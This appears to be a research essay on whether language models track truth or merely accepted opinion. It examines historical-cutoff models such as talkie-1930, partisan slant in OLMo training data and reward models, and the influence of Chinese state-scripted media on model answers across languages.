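A false claim can stay in circulation long after experts reject it. When a journal retracts a paper, copies remain on other websites, and some researchers go on citing it without mentioning the retraction. In 1998, *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's study suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal didn't retract it until 2010, and many news stories from the years in between are still online. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which the 7-billion-parameter version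 of Olmo 3 answers confidently from invalidated research despite the later correction, though one example can't show how often this happens.

Web archives preserve errors that websites have fixed. Developers combine old and new snapshots of Common Crawl, so a language model's training data can still include the 2012 version of a page that its owner corrected in 2020. Removing duplicates doesn't reliably help, because the deduplication program may treat two versions that differ by one sentence as near-copies and keep the older one.

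As a result, a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff, the date of its newest training text. Its effective date on a subject is the date when the state of knowledge best matched its answers. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites *Dated Data* (Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that this date differs from the stated cutoff.

Suppose websites published 100 pages a year with the old answer for ten years, and every page since the correction gives the new one. Two years after the correction, there are 1,000 old pages and 200 new ones. A model that can't tell when a passage was written predicts best by giving the old answer a probability of 83%. At a constant rate of publishing, the new pages take ten years to match the old ones in number. If publishing grows by 25% a year throughout, they take about three. A date in the prompt should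 shorten the lag, because the model can then imitate recent pages.

Later work directly controls the cutoff date of the training text. Luo and colleagues describe families of models with a new cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Most of this work is for financial forecasting, where a model trained on text about later events would seem to predict them.

### Models trained only on old text

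A model with a much earlier training cutoff provides a natural experiment, because its training text contains the accepted answer but not the correction. The largest such model with available results is talkie-1930. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

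Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

To test whether talkie's knowledge ended in 1930, the developers measured how well it predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Its predictions were worse for events after the cutoff, with the steepest decline for the 1950s and 1960s and a levelling off after that.

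In smaller versions of the comparison, the old-text models also showed a little ability to go beyond their training text. The developers gave pairs of old-text and modern models example programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991, and asked them to write new ones. One old-text model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example.

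Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM on text that stops at 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. GPT-1900 is smaller, and its text stops, in principle, at 1900. Luo and colleagues tested all three models. In the table, the science scores are for base models and the event scores are for versions with further training. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and add correct information about the event. The relaxed standard did not require the year.

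| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | talkie-1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.29 billion | 7.24 billion | 13 billion |
| Tokens of old text | 22 billion | 54 billion | 260 billion |
| Easy school science questions answered correctly | 36.7% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| Events before the cutoff recalled, strict standard | 5.6% | 6.2% | 34.5% |
| Events before the cutoff recalled, relaxed standard | 13.5% | 20.3% | 53.3% |

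Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, answered 77.4% of the same science questions correctly. The old-text models are weaker, which limits what they can show about truth. If TypewriterLM repeats an error of its time, it may have failed to learn the evidence against the error, just as it failed to learn most of the events in its books.

The wording of a test also affects a model's score. Luo and colleagues took a test of identifying the most sensible ending to a short passage and rewrote part of it in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. A historical model might therefore reject a true claim only because the sentence sounds modern.

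### Whose consensus the old text contains

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares talkie with its twin on 866 questions written from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. It tests whether each model gives the period's own answer a higher probability than the alternatives. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie did so 44% of the time and the twin 34%. When the task was to write a short passage from a particular point of view, the figures were 25% and 14%.

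These results fit the acceptability account but don't support it over the success account. An answer counted as correct if it matched the period's text, whether or not it was true. Some answers, such as the capital of France, were the same then as now. Style also affects the probability a model assigns to an answer, which gives a model trained on old prose an advantage.

It is also unclear which community's views talkie would follow. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that a historian asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. In one reply, talkie named James Buchanan as the American president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. A claim that scientists abandoned in 1890 may therefore have more support in talkie's training text than the view that replaced it. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*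 adds that surviving archives reflect who could write, which genres people published and what libraries kept. An experimenter could reduce the uncertainty about the period by choosing claims that remained accepted for decades, or by putting a date in the prompt.

### What each account predicts for an error of 1930

Only some outdated claims would distinguish a model that tracks truth as well as its training text allows from one that follows expert opinion. In 1930, for example, biologists believed that humans had 48 chromosomes, and little in print gave a reader reason to expect the correct number, 46. Trained on that text, both models would favour 48.

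Most geologists in 1930 also rejected the idea that the continents had drifted apart. But books described matching coastlines and fossils on the two sides of the Atlantic, which Alfred Wegener had cited as evidence for drift. The acceptability account predicts that a model will favour the claim that the continents are fixed as strongly as any other equally accepted claim. On the success account, the evidence should lower the model's internal score for that claim, even if text that imitates a geology textbook still repeats it.

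Beriberi is a similar case for a model with a 1913 cutoff. Writers before the First World War often blamed the disease on a fungus, but a poor diet causes it (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*). In the 1890s, Christiaan Eijkman had already reported that chickens fed on polished rice developed a similar illness. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens collected 250 passages from 1905 to 1914 on topics that people now understand differently, which would be a good source of further test claims.

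An experimenter could combine the two kinds of error. For each one, let

*s* = ln [*P*(accepted claim) / *P*(claim that replaced it)]

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the claim, or a score from a probe of its internal activity. Then let

*D* = (average *s* for errors that the evidence of the day could not expose) − (average *s* for errors that it could)

If both groups of errors were equally accepted, the acceptability account predicts a *D* near zero and the success account predicts a positive *D*. Suppose a model gives the accepted claim 90% and its successor 10% when the evidence favors neither, but 60% and 40% when the evidence favors the successor. The average log-odds are then 2.20 and 0.41, so *D* is 1.79.

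A positive *D* could also come from dissent that was already in print. Wegener had supporters, so drift appeared as a minority opinion as well as an inference from fossils, and a model that only copied the balance of opinion would give it some weight. The two groups of errors therefore need to match in how many writers dissented. Ideally, the evidence would be in print but nobody would have drawn the conclusion, as with the census tables for the town that everyone believes is growing. Historians would also have to sort the errors before seeing the model's answers, because evidence tends to look more decisive once the outcome is known.

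The modern twin is a useful check. If it also ranks fixed continents above continental drift, the question is probably too hard or too badly worded for a model of that size.

### Tests so far and the problem of hindsight

No published study appears to have compared these two kinds of error in a historical model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) has a suitable method but applies it to modern text. The researchers showed models claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models alternated between favouring what is true and what sounds true. One could do the same with talkie, using examples that people judged the same way in 1930 as they do now, and test claims that they judged differently.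 Because of the swings, testing a single saved version of a model could give a misleading result.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes how to run such a test. The experimenter removes the theory from the training text, provides earlier observations and consistency requirements, and judges whether the system arrives at similar principles. Some of the evidence was decades old by 1911, as astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts.

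If a model succeeded without leaks or hints, it would have used evidence to go beyond an accepted theory. Failure would be weak evidence for either account, since inventing general relativity takes far more than judging which of two claims is more likely to be true. A better way to test the accounts would be to describe both theories to the model and ask which one fits the observations.

Modern models can't take that easier test fairly, because their training text already includes the outcome. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an open 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on pairs of rival explanations. The model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did and Lorentz's aether did not. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with the names disguised, where guessing would score 50%. Relativity was the only case it still got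 right every time, apparently because it recognised the formula.

Telling a modern model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve the problem. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer questions as a writer of the period would. Experts judged 64% of its answers plausible for 1914. With some models, up to 20% of answers contained disclaimers, such as that something was "not yet known" in 1914. The role-playing Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues tested also started with modern knowledge, which may explain why its probe scores still separated the period's errors from truths.

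The developer of GPT-1900 has tried to get a historical model to reach later physics. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one version, the model received evidence of phenomena such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Reinforcement learning trained it to explain why 19th-century physics fails to account for such observations. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

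The experiment shows that training can push a historical model to argue against the physics in its training text. It doesn't isolate the effect of evidence, because the task tells the model in advance that the accepted theory is wrong. A fairer test would include puzzles that the old physics could solve, to check whether the model defends it in those cases. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 had also learned to follow instructions by training on answers that modern language models wrote. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for a stricter version of the model, states that the standard base model's training data includes some text from after 1900.

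### Leaks, scanning errors and modern judges

Later text can get into historical collections when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text for anachronisms, yet its output can still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and refer to the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals that the catalogue dates by their first issue. A journal founded before 1913 could therefore bring in volumes from decades later, including one that mentioned the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

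Luo and colleagues asked three models about events after each model's cutoff, and none gave correct information more than 0.9% of the time. But the weaker models also fail to recall most events from before their cutoffs, so a low rate doesn't prove that their training text contains nothing from after the cutoff. The test also covers historical events and not scientific corrections, the leaks that matter most here. Such corrections could easily appear in modern footnotes and later volumes of scientific journals.

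If a later correction leaked into a model's training data, the model would seem to track the truth. Errors that nobody could have exposed at the time help to detect such leaks. If a model with a 1930 cutoff gives a high probability to 46, the correct number of human chromosomes, its training data probably includes later text, and the experimenter should distrust its answers about other errors too.

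Scanning errors could bias the result the other way. Software transcribed all of talkie's text from images of paper pages. In the developers' experiments, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Conventional scanning software has particular trouble with complicated layouts, so it probably makes more errors in tables of measurements than in prose. It may then transcribe an old textbook's conclusion correctly but garble the figures that contradict it. Newer scanning systems make fewer mistakes, but the developers found that they sometimes insert modern facts.

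These problems also weaken the comparison with the twin. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. The training texts of Talkie and its twin also differ in genre and in the number of scanning errors. A more informative comparison would be to train two models on the same old text and give only one of them a few later pages that contain the corrections.

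Post-training can introduce modern standards even when the original training text is free of them. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, judge how well talkie's replies followed instructions, and trained talkie towards the replies the judge preferred. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this training, an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists, like a modern chatbot. If the judge also preferred replies that are correct by today's knowledge, the training would have rewarded modern truths, or modern opinions, without adding any evidence from 1930.

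Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by building TypewriterLM's example answers from words in the old documents, though modern models helped to select the examples. Testing a base model avoids modern judges. But the base version of talkie recalled only 2.9% of events under the strict standard, compared with 34.5% after post-training. Comparing the probabilities a base model assigns to two written claims is better than asking it a question.

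## Classified political text: claims accepted by one party and rejected by another

Even within one country at one time, the claims people accept can depend on their party. In 1988 the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, asked whether unemployment was better or worse than in 1980, just before Ronald Reagan became president. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports that over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. In 1996 the survey asked about the budget deficit under Bill Clinton, which fell from $255 billion in 1993 to $22 billion in 1997. Only 39% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said it had fallen.

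Elections produce similar claims. After the 2016 election, many Democrats told pollsters that Russia had altered the vote count, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had changed votes. After the 2020 election, many Republicans said that fraud had cost Donald Trump the presidency, but courts and election officials found no fraud large enough to have changed the result.

The acceptability of partisan claims like these depends on the audience's party. If a claim draws no objection 90% of the time among Democrats and 10% of the time among Republicans, the average of 50% describes neither party, so predictions based on acceptability require specifying the party first.

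Testing whether a model tracks truth or a party's opinions requires false claims that are popular with each party. Suppose an experimenter uses only false claims that are popular among Republicans. A model that tracks truth 90% of the time will reject 90% of them, but so will a model that tracks Democratic opinion 90% of the time. To separate the two models, the experimenter also needs false claims that are popular among Democrats, because the first model will reject 90% of those and the second only 10%. A model that rejects both kinds of claim follows neither party, although it might still follow some other community, such as economists or fact-checkers.

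### Political documents in the OLMo 2 data

In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) examined how much partisan text is in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They drew random samples of English documents, excluding code, and used Llama 3.3 70B to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral group includes both nonpolitical pages and political pages that take no evident side.

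| Stage of training | Documents classified | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Later pretraining on more selective text | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Example answers | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

On hand-labelled news articles, the classifier scored 71% on a measure that combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of relevant articles it finds. Small error rates matter because neutral pages are so common. If the classifier wrongly gave a political lean to 2% of the neutral pretraining documents, those mistakes would make up about a third of the documents it labelled left or right. The classifier may also miss more of one side than the other. A later version of the paper used newer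 models as classifiers, and one found 73% of the right-leaning news articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones.

That version also counted the slanted pages from 94 news outlets. In Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, slanted pages from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of all documents, and those from right-leaning outlets made up 0.20%. Some of this imbalance arises because the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones.

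Left-leaning documents also came more often from large news organisations, especially the *Guardian* and HuffPost, while right-leaning documents came more often from blogs and sites such as FreeRepublic and Townhall. In the more selective text, the right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, and the left-leaning sources included Wikipedia. A model that learned only to prefer the style of a large newspaper would therefore tend to prefer left-leaning text too.

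### Where partisan falsehoods could be

None of these figures counts false claims. The later version's classifier instructions mention wording (such as "death tax" for a conservative and "estate tax" for a liberal), support for a party's policies, and whether a document covers only one side of an issue, but not accuracy. "Congress voted in 2001 to phase out the death tax" is true, and its wording leans right. On climate change, Ceron and colleagues found that right-leaning documents stressed economic stability and national sovereignty, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency and scientific authority, and a document can do either without getting any facts wrong.

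Left-leaning and right-leaning documents together make up 5.8% of the pretraining sample. This is best read as a rough upper bound on the share of documents that contain partisan falsehoods, because a neutral news report can also quote a politician's false claim without correcting it. If every document makes the same number of claims, and one in 20 claims in the leaning documents is a partisan falsehood, then such falsehoods make up 0.3% of all claims. An experimenter who picked claims at random would then need about 900 of them to reach odds of 100 to 1, assuming models follow their targets 90% of the time.

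The balance of documents could still affect what a model learns about a disputed claim. Suppose 90% of left-leaning documents that discuss the claim endorse it and 10% of right-leaning ones do. A model that couldn't tell which side a writer was on would predict best by giving the claim a probability of 69% at the pretraining ratio of 2.8 to 1, or 84% at the ratio in the example answers, whether or not the claim is true. A model that can identify the writer's side does better by learning both parties' answers, as with Santa Claus on pages for children and for adults.

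Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 2's positions on policy do resemble those in its training text. For each of eight issues, such as migration and environmental protection, they calculated

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of documents that support the policy and *O* the number that oppose it. They then compared these values with the positions the models took when asked about specific policies. The average correlation was 0.90. With only eight issues, the margin of error on a correlation of that size runs from about 0.53 to 0.98, and the comparison can't show that the documents caused the positions. It also concerns policies and not facts. A model that favours what its text favours, on a question such as how many migrants to admit, may have no truth to track. The result leaves open what happens when most of the political text supports a false claim.

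### Paying people to be accurate

The survey answers about Reagan and Clinton may overstate how far the parties' beliefs differ, because a Democrat who knows that unemployment fell may not want to say so. Prior and colleagues tested this in two national surveys during George W. Bush's presidency. They offered a random group money for each correct answer to questions about economic facts, such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, paying one dollar in 2004 and two in 2008. They set time limits to stop people from looking up the answers.

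They measured partisan bias as the share of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus the share that erred against it. Without payment this was

39.6% − 28.1% = 11.5 points

and with payment it was

34.8% − 28.7% = 6.1 points

so payment removed nearly half of the bias. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. In 2008 a third group got no money, only a message asking them to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 9.9 points in the ordinary survey, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. When the questions mentioned President Bush, payment and the message had about half as much effect, though that difference could be due to chance.

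John Bullock and colleagues reached a similar result with different questions. Their payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half, according to Prior and colleagues. In one experiment Bullock's team also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap narrowed further, so some of the original gap came from guessing. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may guess that it's high because a Republican is president, and paying only for correct answers still gives her a reason to guess.

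Deliberate misreporting is harder to demonstrate, but Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks came close in a 2017 study. They showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Trump's inaugurations and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Republicans chose the picture of Trump's visibly smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Hardly anyone could have made that mistake sincerely, so most of the difference was probably a display of loyalty.

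### How much is loyalty

Later research suggests that such displays account for only a modest part of the gap. Across 44 American studies, payments, appeals for honesty and other methods reduced the average difference between the parties from about 19% of the answer scale to about 14%. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let people search for information before they answered. Payment modestly narrowed the gaps in their answers but, as the Shorenstein Center reports, did not affect the partisan differences in where they searched. On COVID-19, a financial penalty for wrong answers did not reduce the disagreement, and Peterson and Iyengar (2022), in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, concluded that the differences of opinion were genuine.

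People may be more sincere about claims they have never seen before, because they can't be hiding an answer they don't know. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, asked 1,344 liberals and conservatives to judge 20 politically sensitive statements that were new to them. Between 66% and 78% of the partisan difference in their judgments remained when the researchers paid for accuracy, according to Linköping University's *Sincerely misled*, and some people gave up more than seven dollars by sticking to their side's answer. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports similar evidence that the parties' views of the economy after the 2024 election may have been sincere.

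The review *Expressive Survey Responding* argues that many stated beliefs are interchangeable justifications for an allegiance that hardly changes. Someone who drops the claim that unemployment is rising when making it costs two dollars can justify the same vote by pointing to crime or the national debt. On this view, payment does not uncover a more accurate belief that would otherwise guide the person's politics. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, an earlier review, concluded that partisan answers often do not come from sincere, considered differences of belief, but that their actual source is difficult to determine.

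Web text is closer to the unpaid answers. Almost nobody pays bloggers for each correct fact, and political sites constantly mention presidents, which seemed to make people more partisan in the 2008 survey. The writers' sincerity doesn't matter for measuring acceptability, because a claim that people repeat only out of loyalty can still pass without objection. It matters more for the success account. If partisans know facts that they won't admit in a political argument, they may state some of them elsewhere. For example, a man who calls the economy a disaster on a political forum may tell an investment forum that company profits are rising. A model trained on both could learn the true claim as well as the partisan one.

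### Reward models trained on true and false statements

Reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on statements labelled true or false still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases. The labels came from *TruthfulQA*, claims about Wikipedia entries, science questions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by other language models. The researchers also tested three existing reward models trained on people's preferences between answers, and all three leaned left. In both groups, the lean was usually greater in larger models.

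The political examples found in the truth datasets can't explain the left lean, because it appeared in models trained without them. Fulay and colleagues searched for such examples with a list of political keywords and read the ones it flagged. About 2% of *TruthfulQA* was political, and less than 1% of each other dataset. The science questions included 35 about climate change, and the Wikipedia claims included ten about politicians. A separate search of 1,000 examples from each dataset, using GPT-3.5, also found very little political content. The searches could have missed facts that are not political in themselves but that one party accepts more readily, such as those about evolution.

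Another possible cause of the left lean is style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to text containing the word, and so to right-leaning statements. The researchers tested this with a much simpler model that uses only short runs of words, and found that word patterns could explain the lean for only one of the four datasets. But that model can't detect differences that extend over a whole sentence, such as a confident or cautious tone, so style could still explain some of the lean.

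Right-leaning statements may also depend on false claims more often, in which case a reward model that tracked truth would score them lower. Some support comes from several American experiments in which conservatives did worse than liberals at telling true headlines from false ones, though paying participants for accuracy narrowed the difference. Such results depend on which headlines the researchers choose.

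Fulay and colleagues' results by topic fit this explanation poorly. If the facts favoured the left, the left's advantage should be clear on climate change, where scientific findings bear directly on the dispute. When the overall and topic effects in their regression are added, the truthfulness-trained models scored left-leaning statements 0.07 points higher than right-leaning ones on climate change, but 0.23 points higher on labour unions, where there is no comparable body of settled science. Right-leaning statements scored 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 points higher on taxes. Many of the statements also concern what governments should do, which a true-or-false label can't settle.

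The lean may instead come from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues suggest that if a model has already learned a strong political imbalance from web text, later training can only partly change it. OLMo 2's base model already took mostly left-leaning positions, though less strongly than the post-trained versions did. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that base models tended to lean further right than post-trained ones, so the pattern may differ between models or between ways of questioning them. Fulay and colleagues started from Pythia models, which were trained on different data from OLMo 2, and their experiment doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the truth labels.

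One way to separate them would be to train the same base models to reward something unrelated to truth, such as correct spelling. If left-leaning statements still scored higher, the truth labels would not be the cause. The statements should also concern facts with known answers, and each party should be right about half of them. A reward model that tracks truth would score the Republican answer higher on unemployment under Reagan and the Democratic answer higher on the deficit under Clinton, whereas one that favors Democratic answers would score them higher on both.

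## Comparisons across countries: claims accepted because the state promotes them

A government can delete what people who contradict it write, block their websites or imprison them, while a political party can do little more than disapprove of them. A claim the state promotes may therefore draw no public objection even if many citizens privately doubt it.

Asking a model the same questions in two languages can test whether it follows such claims. Most people who write in Chinese live in mainland China, so Chinese text largely reflects what people can say there, while English text comes from many countries. The facts about Chinese politics are the same in both languages, so if a model answers "yes" to a question in Chinese and "no" in English, one answer must be false. If it gives different answers to 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, and something other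 than truth has influenced them.

The correct answer to a question can depend on the language it is asked in. Parents who ask in Danish and in Greek when a child should have a vaccine may need different answers, because countries set their own schedules. A model may also make more mistakes in a language with less training text. The acceptability account predicts more specifically that answers in each language will lean towards what its speakers can say without penalty. As with Santa Claus, though, a model could give each audience its accepted answer and still represent the truth internally.

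### Two Chinese encyclopaedias

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two Chinese-language encyclopaedias, Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since 2015, and most mainland readers use Baidu Baike, which is 16 times as large. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, requires editors to register their real names, and allows only government media as sources for sensitive political pages. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the dissident Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

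They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. For a word *t*, they calculated

*s*(*t*) = (average similarity to positive words) − (average similarity to negative words)

They did this once with words typical of Party propaganda, such as "stability" and "chaos", and once with a general dictionary of praise and criticism. The table gives the difference between the two encyclopaedias in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

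| Subject | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The last row is inconsistent, probably because Baidu Baike has so little text about dissidents. Of 18 people the Party denounces, 12 had more links from pages on Wikipedia than from pages on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Censorship can leave a model with weak associations for such people instead of hostile ones, just as silence about a taboo fact leaves it with few examples of that fact.

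Yang and Roberts then used each set of embeddings to train programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. The choice of encyclopaedia hardly affected overall accuracy, which was 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of program. But the errors differed, and overall accuracy may not reveal a political slant in them. For example, one program trained with Baidu Baike gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, while people and the Wikipedia version labelled it positive. The comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopaedias also differ in their editors and readers.

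### State-scripted news in training text

Both researchers also worked on the largest study of state media and language models, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The team searched CulturaX, an open training set that comes from Common Crawl, for text that overlapped with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles.

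About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, while pages about football and the weather were close to the overall rate. Training text about a Central Committee meeting is therefore far more likely to be scripted than the overall rate suggests.

There were 41 times as many documents matching state text as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison counts copies of state text anywhere on the web, but counts Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When the team also searched for copies of Wikipedia articles, using a collection of similar size, the ratio fell to 12.

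Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites would still keep about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million documents. Scripted sentences are copied onto many pages whose addresses don't reveal where the text came from. Matching text can still be true. For example, a scripted report that the Central Committee met on a certain day is probably accurate.

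AI companies rarely disclose their training text, so the second study looked for traces of it in commercial models. The researchers chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and checked whether its output nearly matched the second half. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. Their training data therefore probably included such text, though a model can reproduce a slogan without favouring it in other answers.

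### Adding scripted news to a model

The third study tested whether scripted text changes a model's answers. Researchers gave copies of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, additional pretraining, each on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same training in following English instructions. GPT-4o judged whether the copies' answers to 144 prompts about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a version without the additional pretraining.

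After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese prompts almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The researchers first saved the model at this point, so fewer articles might have been enough. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with simplified Chinese.

When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered no and described China as a democratic country. The version trained on other state-controlled news also answered no but described a hybrid system, and the version trained on web pages still answered yes.

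The experiment shows that scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to the government, but not how much of the slant in commercial models comes from such news. Text added late in training tends to affect a model more, and the scripted articles were added after pretraining. All three collections made answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the largest effect, perhaps because it repeats the same phrases. Controlled training experiments suggest that models learn a falsehood more easily when it is consistent.

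### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English versions of the same prompts. They read both answers in the same language, so they couldn't tell which answer came from which prompt. For prompts about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For prompts on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so answers to Chinese prompts were not more favourable in general.

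The team repeated the comparison with language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, so the difference persisted in more capable models. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States. The fifth study found the same lean towards China in answers to 952 questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Party.

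The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or those in English were slightly more favourable. The pattern held when the team compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead of the language's home country.

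The researchers ran these audits between 2023 and early 2025 and have since repeated several on newer models. According to *Model Audit*, a page on their companion website, all nine newer models they tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, including China. With that many countries, the margin of error runs from about −0.80 to −0.94.

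DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows a weakness of this method. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, because the English answers were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* compares models within each language and ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most pro-China of the nine in both. A small difference between languages may therefore mean that a model's answers reflect the same community's views in both languages, rather than the truth.

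Messing also reports that newer models complete many more of the memorised state phrases. Part of this rise may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write four times as much, and the scoring program searched their whole reply for a match.

### Favourable answers and false answers

Waight and colleagues measured which answer was more favourable to a government, not which was true. An answer about falling poverty in China and one about censorship can both be accurate, though the first is more flattering. English text is not a neutral standard either. If English-language writers are unfairly hostile to a government, a more favourable answer may be closer to the truth.

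The researchers acknowledge that each study alone has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. The language comparisons could partly reflect the sincere opinions of Chinese writers. Countries without a free press also differ from others in wealth and in how much text they put online. Still, a rival explanation has to account for both the extra effect of scripted news in the Llama experiment and the pattern across countries.

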